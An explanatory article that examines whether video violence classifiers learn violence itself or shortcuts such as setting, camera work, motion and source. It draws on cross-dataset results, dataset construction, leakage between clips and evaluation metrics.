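# Does a video violence classifier learn violence or surface cues? What cross-dataset tests show

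## Violence classifiers and the question of what they have learned

A violence classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a short video clip shows violence. Researchers build such models mostly for surveillance, where cameras record far more footage than people could watch. They train a classifier on clips that people have labelled violent or non-violent, then test it on labelled clips it hasn't seen. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026), Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues trained three small classifiers on SCVD, a dataset of surveillance-camera clips that Aremu, Li and colleagues introduced in *SSIVD-Net* (2022). All three were about 99% accurate on SCVD clips kept out of training, but only 63% to 70% accurate on clips from two other datasets, RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations (RLVS).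 About half the clips in each of those datasets are violent, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

The low scores do not establish that the models learned something peculiar to SCVD instead of what violence is, though that may well be true. A model that recognises fights in general could still do badly on footage that is darker or blurrier than anything in its training set. High scores are not proof that a model has learned what violence is either, because a model that has learned nothing about fights could do well wherever the same surface cues appear. What do results like these show about whether a classifier has learned violence as a general concept, or only the scenes, camera work, crowds and motion that went with it in training?

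This literature has no settled definition of violence. *An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* (Mumtaz, Ejaz and colleagues, 2022) counts any brutal act as violence, such as hitting, damaging, destroying or injuring. *Learning to Detect Violent Videos using Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory* (Sudhakaran and Lanz, 2017) uses the word for aggressive human behaviour, not the presence of blood or fire. *Bus Violence* (Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues, 2022) also includes snatching an object from another passenger. A classifier can only learn the definition its labels follow, which matters when researchers test it against labels that follow a different one.

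### From clip to probability

Early systems used features that researchers designed by hand. Mumtaz and colleagues trace the field back to a 2002 method that used the paths of people's movements and the orientation of their limbs. For about a decade afterwards, most systems passed similar features, often the apparent motion between frames, to a simple classifier. Researchers could at least say what these systems responded to, because they had chosen the features. A deep network forms its own features from the frames during training, without anyone choosing them.

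The models of Coşkun and colleagues take 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and shrink them to 224 by 224 pixels. An image network called MobileNetV2 turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes it. Another component, the temporal head, combines the 16 lists into a single probability, and the system classifies the clip as violent if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the probability moves towards 1 for clips labelled violent and towards 0 for the rest. The label is the only information about violence that training provides. It doesn't show who struck whom or where in the frame, so the models can learn to use any feature that helps predict the label.

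Two of the three temporal heads in that experiment are recurrent layers, which process the frames in order and update a running summary. Sudhakaran and Lanz built an earlier violence classifier the same way, using the summary after the last frame to make the final decision. Frame order can matter a good deal. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that a model which only pools its predictions from separate frames may be unable to tell a door opening from a door closing. In a 3D convolutional network, the filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across an image, also extend over several frames, so they can respond to motion directly. This makes the network larger, with 79 million adjustable weights against 9 million for the recurrent model in Carreira and Zisserman's comparison.

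SlowFast, which Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues introduced in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018), has two pathways. One processes about two frames per second in detail to capture what is in the scene. The other processes eight times as many frames, with far fewer features per frame, to capture movement. The network joins the two before it classifies the clip. Video transformers replace most of the fixed filters with self-attention, which calculates how much each patch of video should draw on every other patch. *Video Swin Transformer* (2021) limits this calculation to local blocks of space and time, and shifts the blocks between layers so that information can cross their borders.

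A video-language model is a much larger system, pretrained on video and text, that answers questions about a clip in words. *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) describes one such model, InternVL3, as a vision encoder and a language encoder that map their features into a shared representation. Such a model may not need a violence dataset. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) tested several on surveillance clips with a fixed written instruction and no further training.

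The smaller models are seldom trained from scratch either, because the common violence datasets have only a few hundred to about two thousand clips. Developers usually take a network trained for another task and replace its last layer with one that outputs violent or non-violent, as Ciampi and colleagues did. The network has usually learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or the actions in Kinetics, a set of YouTube clips whose first version had 400 classes of human action and about 240,000 training clips. This pretraining can improve accuracy a lot. On HMDB-51, a small benchmark of 51 actions, Carreira and Zisserman's recurrent model reached 18.3% accuracy with no pretraining, 36.0% after ImageNet, and 53.4% after ImageNet and Kinetics together. Their 3D network improved from 24.3% to 49.4% with Kinetics alone. On ice-hockey fights, where accuracy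 was already high, ImageNet pretraining improved Sudhakaran and Lanz's model from 94.1% to 96%.

Kinetics has classes for punching and hugging, so a network pretrained on it probably has features that help distinguish the two. It presumably also has features for places, equipment and camera motion, since those help identify actions too. Training on violence clips then determines which of these features the output depends on.

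### Scoring a classifier

A held-out test uses unseen clips from the dataset that supplied the training clips (the source), while a cross-dataset test uses clips from a different dataset (the target). In a cross-dataset test, no labelled target clip may be used for training or model selection. Selection is included because training produces many versions of a model, and a researcher who keeps the one that does best on the target has used target labels to choose the model. Coşkun and colleagues chose their versions using only source clips and ran the cross-dataset tests afterwards.

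Suppose a classifier goes through 100 violent and 100 non-violent clips from a target dataset, with these results:

| | Flagged as violent | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violent clips | 60 | 40 |
| 100 non-violent clips | 25 | 75 |

Accuracy is the share of all clips that the classifier gets right, here (60 + 75) / 200, or 67.5%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-violent clips that it flags, 25%. The miss rate is the share of violent clips that it doesn't flag, 40%. A second classifier that caught 95 of the violent clips but also flagged 60 of the non-violent ones would have the same accuracy, but its miss rate of 5% and false alarm rate of 60% would make it a very different product for anyone staffing a control room.

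All three figures depend on where the threshold sits. The AUC, short for area under the curve, does not. The curve in question plots the share of violent clips caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from the strictest setting to the loosest. The area beneath it has a simple meaning, which *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives: it equals the chance that a random violent clip gets a higher score than a random non-violent one. In symbols,

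AUC = ∫ f(x) G(x) dx,

where f is the distribution of scores among violent clips and G(x) is the share of non-violent clips that score below x. For each violent clip one asks what fraction of the non-violent clips it outranks, and then averages over the violent clips. Random scores give 0.5. At the other end, as *LxCIM* (2025) notes, an AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two classes without error.

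That threshold may not be the one the classifier uses. If every violent clip in a new dataset scored between 0.3 and 0.4 and every harmless one between 0.1 and 0.2, the AUC would be 1, but a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 would flag nothing. In a threshold shift like this, the scores still rank the clips well but have all moved, so the old threshold gives wrong decisions. Something similar may have happened to one of the SCVD models, which had 63% accuracy on RLVS and an AUC of 0.84. But a high AUC doesn't show why the ranking is right. If the violent clips in a dataset also had the shakiest camera, a model that measured only camera shake would rank the clips very well.

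### Surface cues and shortcuts

Camera shake in that example is a surface cue, a feature of the footage that correlates with the label in a dataset but is not itself violence. An ice rink or a broadcaster's watermark could also be a surface cue. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a surface cue and works only where the cue still correlates with the label.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to guessing when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had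 learned location. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures with the same arrangement can't show which rule a network has learned, however many pictures are used. For the same reason, the 99% on held-out SCVD clips is weaker evidence than it seems that the classifier learned to recognize violence.

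Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The token is a provenance cue, meaning a cue that reveals where an item came from. A video classifier can use title cards, resolution and compression in the same way if violent and non-violent clips come from different sources.

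Cross-dataset testing as a check on such problems goes back to object recognition in photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros complained that virtually nobody trained on one dataset and tested on another, though all the datasets supposedly sampled the same visual world. When they did this with six datasets, the average score for finding pictures that contain cars was 53.4% if the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% if they came from different ones. They also trained a classifier to identify which of twelve datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, so the datasets evidently differed in recognisable ways.

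Torralba and Efros also observed that a dataset's negative examples, those that don't show the object, affect what a classifier learns. If every picture of a boat shows water, a classifier can identify boats by the water, unless the pictures without boats include many rivers and lakes. The equivalent in violence detection is the hard negative, a non-violent clip that resembles violence, such as a hug or shadow-boxing.

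They meant the test chiefly to diagnose datasets, though, and were careful about blaming the algorithm. If a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm trained on it will recognise a family saloon from the side. Using a low cross-dataset score to judge whether one model has grasped a concept goes beyond how they used the test.

### Two senses of learning the concept

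Saying that a classifier "has learned violence" can mean two things, and the evidence for each is different. In the behavioural sense, its output tracks whether violence occurs and does not change with the scene, camera, crowd or amount of motion. In the representational sense, a variable inside the network tracks violence in that way and drives the output. Correct output and an internal variable for violence can each occur without the other. A network might contain such a variable, perhaps from pretraining, while its last layer gives most of the weight to something else. Or a combination of cues might produce the right output on every clip anyone has tried, although nothing inside the network corresponds to violence.

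Researchers often infer what a model has learned from its good scores. Sudhakaran and Lanz noticed that the non-violent clips in their ice-hockey dataset include players hugging and exchanging high fives, which a crude detector of players closing in on each other would mistake for fights. Their model, which was 97.1% accurate, largely avoided this mistake, and they took that as a sign that it encodes the motion of limbs and the reactions of the people involved. The argument has some force, since hugs are hard to tell from fights and nearly all the clips share the same background. But it rules out only the crude detector. The model could have done just as well using any other cue that separates fights from celebrations in filmed hockey, such as the way the camera frames them.

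Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology to such cases, proposing that researchers not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that a model is using a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues add that networks may well be able to acquire high-level abilities.

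A model can also rely on both violence and surface cues. Sudhakaran and Lanz's model did slightly worse on a dataset of crowd scenes than on hockey. They found that in most of the violent crowd clips, only a few people fight while the rest look on, and concluded that the bystanders push the output towards non-violent. If they are right, the output depends on both the fight and what most people in the frame are doing.

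A toy model makes the point more exactly. Let V be +1 if a clip contains violence and −1 if it does not, let C be +1 if some surface cue is present and −1 if it is absent, and let the classifier compute

score = a·V + b·C,

with a and b both positive, and flag the clip when the score is above zero. In a source dataset where violence and the cue always go together, V equals C, the score is (a + b)·V, and every clip comes out right however the weight divides between a and b. Now take clips where the two disagree, such as a fight without the cue. The score becomes (a − b)·V, which has the right sign only if a is larger than b. A classifier with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 gets every one of these clips wrong, although violence raises its score each time. One with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 gets them all right, although the cue moves its score two-thirds as much as violence does. Real classifiers respond to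 many cues at once and do not add them up so neatly. Still, it makes better sense to ask how large a and b are than to ask whether a classifier has learned violence, yes or no, and measuring them takes clips in which violence changes while the cue stays the same, and the reverse.

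## How datasets tie violence to scene, camera and crowd

Most violence datasets contain few violent clips without the usual surface cues, and few non-violent clips with them, because of how researchers collect footage. They look for fights mostly on YouTube, in films and in sport, and then need non-violent clips for comparison. If those come from other places, or from a different kind of search, a clip's origin predicts both its look and its label, as the hospital did with the pneumonia scans.

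Movies Fight, a set of 200 two-second clips, is probably the clearest case. *Fast Fight Detection* (Serrano Gracia, Deniz Suarez and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 100 fights come from action films and the 100 non-fights from public action-recognition datasets. *RWF-2000* (Cheng, Cai and Li, 2019) instead describes all 200 clips as extracts from short films. But two of the people who made Movies Fight co-wrote *Fast Fight Detection*, and Sudhakaran and Lanz also say the non-fights come from action-recognition datasets. If *Fast Fight Detection* is right, a model that only distinguished films from action-recognition footage would be 100% accurate on held-out clips.

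Movies Fight is an easy dataset. Islam, Rukonuzzaman and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Two-Stream Network for Violence Detection Using Separable Convolutional LSTM*, list five earlier models with 100% accuracy on it, and all three versions of their own model also reached 100%. Aktı, Tataroğlu and Ekenel (2020), in *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras*, trained the same model design separately on three datasets. Its accuracy on held-out clips was 100% for Movies Fight, about 98% for Hockey Fight and about 69% for Surveillance Camera Fight, which they had just collected. The model had 240 training clips from the surveillance dataset and 160 from Movies Fight, so a shortage of training clips can't explain the low score. Aktı and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of the surveillance footage. A difference in source between the fight and non-fight clips in Movies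 Fight would also help explain the gap, though film fights may simply be easier to see.

Sometimes only part of a class comes from a different source. Surveillance Camera Fight is mostly YouTube footage, but Aktı and colleagues took some of the non-fight clips from CamNet and Synopsis, two existing collections of surveillance video. Suppose a share s of the non-violent clips, and none of the violent ones, comes from such a collection. A rule that labels every clip violent unless it comes from the collection gets all the violent clips right and a share s of the non-violent ones. If the classes are equal in size, its accuracy is (1 + s) / 2. Aktı and colleagues do not give s, but at 30% the rule would be 65% accurate. That is far below 95%, but a model could still use the rule for clips it would otherwise get wrong.

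### Twelve datasets

All 1,000 clips in Hockey Fight come from National Hockey League games, and half of them show fights. The rink and the kit are much the same in both halves, so a classifier can't use them to identify fights unless the hockey clips are mixed with others. For one experiment, Serrano Gracia and colleagues pooled the fights from Hockey Fight and Movies Fight with clips of punching and sumo from UCF101, a YouTube collection of 101 kinds of action. Unless the non-fight clips also included plenty of hockey, ice would have been a good sign of a fight.

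Hassner, Itcher and Kliper-Gross, in *Violent Flows*, collected 246 crowd clips, half of them violent, from 214 YouTube addresses. Sudhakaran and Lanz say most of the footage comes from trouble at football matches. For RLVS, Soliman, Kamal and El-Massih Nashed, in *Violence Recognition from Videos using Deep Learning Techniques*, gathered 1,000 violent and 1,000 non-violent clips. *A lightweight convolutional neural network architecture for violence detection in video sequences* describes the violent clips as fights in varied settings and the rest as simple activities such as walking, playing, singing and eating. People often sing and eat in places where fights are rare, and they film these activities for different reasons than they film fights. Ciampi and colleagues describe RLVS as footage from fixed surveillance cameras, but Kollias, Senadeera and colleagues (2025), in *DVD*, also list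 film scenes and other recordings in it, which leaves more room for the camera work to differ between the classes.

Cheng and colleagues used only surveillance video for RWF-2000. They searched YouTube in several languages for phrases such as "real fights" and "violence under surveillance", cut 2,000 five-second clips from about 1,000 videos, and labelled each clip. They describe no separate search for harmless footage, so many of the non-violent clips probably show the same streets and shops as the violent ones, a little earlier or later. In *Weakly Supervised Two-Stage Training Scheme for Deep Video Fight Detection Model*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2022) deliberately took most of their non-fight clips from the moments before and after a fight. Their dataset, VFD-2000, has 2,490 clips from 200 YouTube videos. Aremu and colleagues also collected SCVD from YouTube, using a script that searched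 by location to cover many parts of the world. They removed noisy and staged videos, which left about 500.

AIRTLab and Bus Violence are acted, so their makers could control what differs between the classes. Sernani, Falcionelli and colleagues (2021) filmed all of AIRTLab in one room, with two to four amateur actors per clip. The non-violent clips are hard negatives such as hugs, high fives and clapping. Their paper, *Deep Learning for Automatic Violence Detection*, lists the absence of real violence among the dataset's limitations. Ciampi and colleagues filmed Bus Violence on a moving bus with ten actors, who changed clothes from time to time. Both classes therefore have the same setting and people, but the level of activity differs, because the violent clips show fights, damage to the bus and robbery, while people in the non-violent clips only sit, stand or walk.

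UCF-Crime and XD-Violence consist mostly of much longer videos with one label each. A five-minute video labelled violent might contain a single 20-second fight. Cutting it into five-second clips and giving each the video's label would produce 60 "violent" training clips, about 56 of them without a fight. From those 56, a model can learn only what the place and the people look like. Kollias and colleagues avoided this in DVD by labelling 500 YouTube videos frame by frame, so that each video provides both violent and non-violent examples.

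| Dataset | Violent | Non-violent | Length and split | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey Fight | 500 clips: fights in professional games | 500: other moments in such games | About 2 s; five preset parts | Serrano Gracia and colleagues; Hassner and colleagues |
| Movies Fight | 100: fights in films | 100: clips from action-recognition datasets | About 2 s; split varies by paper | Serrano Gracia and colleagues |
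| Violent-Flows (Crowd Violence) | 123: violent crowds | 123: other crowds | 1–6.5 s; five parts that share no scene or source clip | Hassner and colleagues |
| Surveillance Camera Fight | 150: fights, mostly from YouTube | 150: YouTube, CamNet and Synopsis | 2 s; 80/20, no grouping by source mentioned | Aktı and colleagues |
| RLVS | 1,000: fights in varied settings | 1,000: everyday activities | 3–7 s; 80/20 | Soliman and colleagues; Kollias and colleagues |
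| RWF-2000 | 1,000: any violence on surveillance video | 1,000: apparently from the same searches | 5 s; 80/20, meant to separate source videos | Cheng and colleagues |
| SCVD | Violence with or without weapons | Normal surveillance scenes | About 500 videos, cut to 5–10 s | Aremu and colleagues |
| AIRTLab | 230: acted blows, stabbings, gunshots | 120: acted hugs, high fives, clapping | 2–14 s; random 80/20 split of 16-frame pieces | Sernani and colleagues |
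| Bus Violence | 700: acted fights, damage, robbery | 700: sitting, standing, walking | 16–48 frames; its makers tested on all of it | Ciampi and colleagues |
| UCF-Crime | 950 videos: 13 kinds of crime or incident | 950: other videos | 1–10 min, one label per video | Cheng and colleagues; Kollias and colleagues |
| XD-Violence | About 2,400 videos: violent acts, weapons, explosions and the like | About 2,350: other videos | 10 s to over 10 min, one label per video | Kollias and colleagues |
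| DVD | About 900,000 frames | About 1.6 million frames of the same videos | 15 s–20 min; 55/15/30, checked by hand for leakage | Kollias and colleagues |

### What counts as violent

*VSD2014*, which introduced a dataset of violent scenes from films and web videos, points out that methods are very difficult to compare because there is no common definition of violence. Aktı and colleagues define a fight as an incident that involves two or more people and is serious enough that someone should step in. Cheng and colleagues accepted anything that looked violent to them, including robbery, explosions and blood. UCF-Crime's categories include shoplifting, arson and accidents.

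Snatching a passenger's phone and walking off counts as violence in Bus Violence but not as fighting under Aktı and colleagues' definition, so a classifier that followed their labels would be marked wrong on Bus Violence for ignoring the theft. The conflict is worse with Hockey Fight, whose non-violent half is ordinary play and presumably includes body checks, where one player slams into another within the rules. The same collision between bus passengers would probably count as violent. A model that had learned the labels of both Hockey Fight and Bus Violence perfectly would have to use the setting to decide, because the setting is part of what those labels mean.

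Labels also differ in where violence starts and stops. The annotators of DVD included a few extra frames or seconds around each event, and counted short pauses as violent if people stayed in a confrontational position. Qi and colleagues drew their non-fight clips mainly from the moments just before and after a fight. A clip of two people squaring up could therefore be labeled violent in DVD but non-fight in Qi and colleagues' dataset.

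### Which cues could give the label away

Place is the most obvious cue. Islam and colleagues argue that background matters much less for violence than for golf, where green grass may be a good sign of the action. That is reasonable for violence in general, but background can still be informative in a particular dataset. The difference in origin in Movies Fight is documented, and it almost certainly means the places differ too. In RLVS, fights and everyday activities plausibly happen in different places, but nobody appears to have counted. AIRTLab rules out this cue by using a single room.

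Camera work differs between datasets. Aktı and colleagues note that cameras at hockey games and on film sets zoom and move, while surveillance cameras mostly stay still. It is harder to establish whether camera work also differs between the violent and non-violent clips within one dataset. In Hockey Fight, the fight usually involves two people and fills almost the entire frame, according to *Efficient Human Violence Recognition for Surveillance in Real Time*. If the camera shows ordinary play from further away, the size of the players on screen would predict the label. In RLVS, camera shake could predict the label if bystanders filmed the fights on phones and the everyday scenes came from steadier cameras. Both differences are plausible, but neither is documented. Camera position is less likely to predict the label in AIRTLab, because Sernani and colleagues filmed every action, violent or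 not, from the same two corners.

For resolution, two datasets come with figures. Cheng and colleagues report that the proportion of violent clips in RWF-2000 is almost the same at every resolution. In Bus Violence, each of the three cameras has its own resolution, and the clips divide like this:

| Resolution | Violent | Non-violent |
|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 960 | 212 | 240 |
| 960 × 540 | 222 | 210 |
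| 352 × 288 | 266 | 250 |

The best guess from resolution alone is non-violent for the first row and violent for the other two. That guess is right for 240 + 222 + 266 = 728 of the 1,400 clips, or 52%, so resolution is nearly useless as a shortcut there. Movies Fight may be different, because its clips come in two frame sizes, according to Sernani and colleagues. If each size matches one of the two origins, frame size would reveal the label. Hassner and colleagues resized all the Violent-Flows clips to 320 by 240 pixels and compressed them in the same way. That removes differences in file format, but clips that were blurry or badly compressed on YouTube stay that way. A watermark would also remain visible unless it was very small.

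The number of people and the distance between them could plausibly be a cue in Bus Violence, though this hasn't been measured. A fight or a robbery brings passengers together, while people who sit or stand can keep apart. Closeness is partly a feature of fighting itself, since people have to be near each other to throw punches. It becomes a shortcut when a dataset has few harmless clips of people close together. AIRTLab includes such clips, showing hugs and high fives, and every clip has two to four actors whatever the label. Violent-Flows has crowds in both classes, so the presence of a crowd doesn't distinguish them.

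Serrano Gracia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on motion, although they were trying to build a fast detector rather than expose a shortcut. They subtracted each frame from the next and kept the pixels that changed by more than a set amount, which left patches of movement. For the eight largest patches, they recorded little more than size, shape, position and distance from one another. A simple classifier using only these measurements was 97.8% accurate on Movies Fight and 82.4% on Hockey Fight. They had chosen the settings on Movies Fight, so that score is somewhat inflated. Still, the classifier got nearly every Movies Fight clip right without any information about faces, limbs or who hit whom. Fights tended to produce larger patches that were closer together, which may be a real feature of fights. But they note that camera movement also produces large, elongated patches,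 so the measurements reflect both the people's movement and the camera's.

Bus Violence probably makes the amount of motion an even easier cue. A model could learn to flag vigorous movement, and training would not correct this because the dataset has no clips of passengers dancing, hugging or hurrying for the door. The view through the windows moves in both classes, so counting changed pixels might not be enough to separate them, but measuring movement inside the bus could well be. Ciampi and colleagues describe what the passengers do in each class, but it is an inference, still to be tested, that the amount of movement inside the bus alone separates the classes.

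Violent videos online can contain traces of editing. When Qi and colleagues cut up YouTube videos of fights, they found introductions, transition animations, black screens and special filters, which they removed by hand. Researchers at NTU, a university in Singapore, discarded videos with slow motion or shaded borders, and recordings of a screen, when they built a dataset of fights. RLVS includes film scenes as well as YouTube recordings, so its violent half plausibly contains enough of these features to help a classifier, but whether it does is unknown.

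Clip length can affect a classifier's input even though most classifiers process a fixed number of frames. If a classifier takes 16 evenly spaced frames, they are about an eighth of a second apart in a two-second clip and nearly a second apart in a 14-second one. People move further between frames in the longer clip, and a model can detect that. AIRTLab's clips range from two to 14 seconds, so length could matter if violent clips tended to be longer. The counts that Sernani and colleagues give for their 16-frame pieces imply an average of about 10.3 pieces per violent clip and 9.7 per non-violent clip, or roughly 5.5 and 5.2 seconds. A difference that small is unlikely to help a classifier much. Every clip in RWF-2000 lasts five seconds, so length can't help there at all.

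### Clips from the same source video

A different problem arises when researchers cut several clips from one video. The clips usually share a place, a camera, the light and the people. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, a classifier can label a test clip by its resemblance to one whose label it has already learned. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. Let q be the share of test clips with a relative in the training set, m the accuracy on those clips and g the accuracy on the rest. Then

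held-out accuracy = q·m + (1 − q)·g.

RWF-2000 has about two clips per source video. If every video had exactly two, a purely random 80/20 split would leave about 80% of test clips with the other clip from their video in the training set. A classifier that was 98% accurate on those test clips and 75% accurate on clips from new videos would score 93.4% on the test set, about 18 percentage points above its accuracy on new videos.

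Cheng and colleagues tried to prevent this. They recorded the source of every clip, used a script to divide the clips by source, and then checked the most similar 30% by hand. However, they write that the script kept clips from the same source out of the same part of the split, which is the opposite of what they wanted. If the script did this, then whenever a test clip shared its source with another clip, that other clip would be in the training set. This is most likely a wording mistake, and the record of sources could be used to check.

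Clips from the same source video inflate the test score only if they tend to share a label. Suppose a source video in RWF-2000 or VFD-2000 provides one clip of a fight and one of the quiet street before it, and one is used for training and the other for testing. A classifier that memorised the street from the training clip would get the test clip wrong. The risk of an inflated score is much greater when researchers cut a single labelled clip into pieces, because all the pieces have the same label.

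Sernani and colleagues divided AIRTLab's clips into 3,537 pieces of 16 frames and repeated a random 80/20 split five times. They appear to have split the pieces rather than whole clips, because the test sets in two different splits both have exactly 476 violent and 232 non-violent pieces. That match is expected when drawing pieces at random but very unlikely when drawing whole clips of varying length. There are about ten pieces per clip, so nearly every test piece must have had several others from the same clip in the training set. The accuracy of their three main models, about 96% to 97%, is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on a new performance. Splitting by clip would not solve this either, because the dataset has each performance from two cameras, and both views would need to stay on the same side of the split.

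Sernani and colleagues also divided pieces of the Violent-Flows videos randomly between training and testing. Hassner and colleagues, who made the dataset, had split it into five parts, kept clips from the same YouTube video or scene in the same part, and always tested on a part left out of training. Their own method was 81.3% accurate. The best model of Sernani and colleagues was 99.6% accurate with the random split, but it was also a far more capable network, so the difference does not measure leakage. Another of their networks, which had no pretraining, was only 84.2% accurate with the same random split, so having related clips in the training set evidently does not guarantee a high score. Measuring the effect would require training the same model under both kinds of split.

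DVD's makers checked its split by hand for leakage, while Aktı and colleagues describe an 80/20 split of Surveillance Camera Fight without mentioning source videos. Testing on a different dataset should remove most leakage, though perhaps not all, because RLVS, RWF-2000, SCVD and Surveillance Camera Fight all include YouTube videos, and a widely shared video of a fight could easily be in more than one of them.

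## How well classifiers do on datasets they were not trained on

Classifiers nearly always do much worse on a new dataset than on unseen clips from the dataset they were trained on. Accuracy usually falls to between 50% and 80%, and guessing would give about 50%.

Videos that appear in more than one dataset could make even these scores too high, but the overlap seems to be small. Senadeera, Rauf and colleagues (2025), in *FuseMamba-VD*, looked for duplicates in RWF-2000, RLVS, Surveillance Camera Fight and VioPeru (280 clips from municipal security cameras in Peru). They used a pretrained video network to compare every test clip with every training clip, then checked the most similar pairs by eye. They found one video in both the RLVS test set and the RWF-2000 training set. They did not remove duplicates within the training sets, so there may be a few more.

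### Three datasets tested in every direction

Coşkun and colleagues trained their three MobileNetV2 models on SCVD, RWF-2000 and RLVS separately, then on each pair of datasets, then on all three. They left out SCVD's clips of violence with weapons so that the labels would match better, which gave them 6,105 clips in total. These are the results of training on a single dataset, with the range across the three models:

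| Trained on | Tested on SCVD | Tested on RWF-2000 | Tested on RLVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 98.8–99.4%, AUC 1.00 | 63.6–67.0%, AUC 0.71–0.73 | 62.7–70.0%, AUC 0.77–0.84 |
| RWF-2000 | 66.0–67.9%, AUC 0.70–0.74 | 78.5–82.8%, AUC 0.89–0.90 | 65.7–72.0%, AUC 0.85–0.875 |
| RLVS | 58.3–63.2%, AUC 0.63–0.65 | 59.6–62.0%, AUC 0.705–0.71 | 96.3–96.7%, AUC 0.99 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 300 clips per dataset, the size Coşkun and colleagues give for the experiment with all three datasets. At that size, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so most of the differences between the three models are too small to interpret. The gap between held-out and cross-dataset accuracy is much larger, at least 29 points for the models trained on SCVD or RLVS.

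Some of the gap may come from inflated held-out scores. About 2,100 of the clips came from SCVD, which has only about 500 source videos, so each video must have supplied roughly four clips on average. Coşkun and colleagues describe no step to keep clips from the same video together. If they split the clips at random, nearly every SCVD test clip came from a video that also had clips in the training set, probably with the same label. They also seem to have made their own split of RWF-2000, since their test set has 297 clips and the official one has 400. The cross-dataset scores don't have this problem, so the gap could exaggerate how much worse the models do on new footage.

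Transfer also depended on direction. Models trained on RWF-2000 ranked RLVS clips almost as well as unseen RWF-2000 clips, but models trained on RLVS reached an AUC of only about 0.71 on RWF-2000. Training on SCVD and testing on RLVS gave an AUC of 0.77 to 0.84, while the reverse gave about 0.64. This suggests that transfer depends on more than how different two datasets look, since that alone should make both directions about equally hard.

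This asymmetry is partly because RLVS is easier to test on, but some of it remains when each result is compared with that of the same model trained on the target dataset. The AUC is 0.12 to 0.14 lower for models trained on RWF-2000 and tested on RLVS, and 0.18 to 0.19 lower for models trained on RLVS and tested on RWF-2000.

The non-violent clips may explain why models transfer better from RWF-2000 to RLVS than the reverse. Many of those in RWF-2000 probably share their setting with the fights, so a model has to use people's behaviour to tell them apart. The non-violent clips in RLVS show everyday activities, and a much cruder rule could be enough to separate these from fights. That rule would be of little use on RWF-2000, but a model trained on RWF-2000 would easily classify the RLVS clips. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

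Coşkun and colleagues conclude that the models depend strongly on their training dataset. They recommend adjusting a system to local footage before using it.

### Acted, sporting and film violence as training material

SCVD and RWF-2000 both consist of surveillance footage. In *Performance Analysis of X3D-XS Architecture for Cross-Domain Real-World Violence Detection*, Hasibuan, Dewi and Ichwan (2026) used training clips that are less like ordinary street violence. They trained X3D-XS, a very small 3D convolutional network, on AIRTLab, Hockey Fight and Movies Fight separately, then on all three together, and tested every version on RLVS.

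Their figures correspond exactly to a test set of 105 violent and 101 non-violent clips, about a tenth of RLVS. With those counts one can work out the false alarm rates, which they do not report:

| Trained on | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRTLab | 60.2% | 15% | 65% | 0.571 |
| Hockey Fight | 61.2% | 53% | 24% | 0.669 |
| Movies Fight | 49.5% | 8% | 95% | 0.448 |
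| All three | 62.6% | 6% | 70% | 0.666 |

The model trained on Movies Fight flagged 193 of the 206 clips. Flagging all of them would have been slightly more accurate, at 51.0%. The model's AUC is below 0.5, but with so few clips the standard error is about 0.04, so the result is consistent with guessing. The model may have learned to tell action films from action-recognition footage, which appear to be the two sources of the clips in Movies Fight. Training on only about 150 clips could also explain the result.

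The combined model caught 94% of the violent clips, but it also flagged 70% of the harmless ones. Its AUC is no better than that of the model trained on hockey alone, and it classified only three more clips correctly. Hasibuan and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the combined training and cite the 94% figure, which is weak evidence given these results. They also argue that the low accuracy comes from small, uniform training datasets and not from the network.

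They also describe AIRTLab as real footage from surveillance cameras and members of the public, and take its 60% as a sign that a small amount of real footage is not enough. But all of AIRTLab is acted, so the 60% does not show how well a similar amount of real footage would work.

### Adding more training datasets

A model that has to handle several datasets at once has more reason to find what their violent clips have in common. The two-dataset experiments of Coşkun and colleagues test whether this helps on a third dataset:

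| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC | Best AUC after training on only one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCVD and RWF-2000 | RLVS | 76.7–79.3% | 0.869–0.874 | 0.875 |
| SCVD and RLVS | RWF-2000 | 66.7–67.7% | 0.753–0.774 | 0.734 |
| RWF-2000 and RLVS | SCVD | 68.9–73.8% | 0.745–0.780 | 0.742 |

Training on a second dataset helped a little. On RLVS, accuracy rose by several points but the AUC did not, so the models probably ranked the clips no better and only had a more suitable threshold. On RWF-2000 and SCVD, the ranking improved slightly. Because two datasets contain about twice as many clips as one, the experiment can't separate the benefit of more varied clips from the benefit of more clips.

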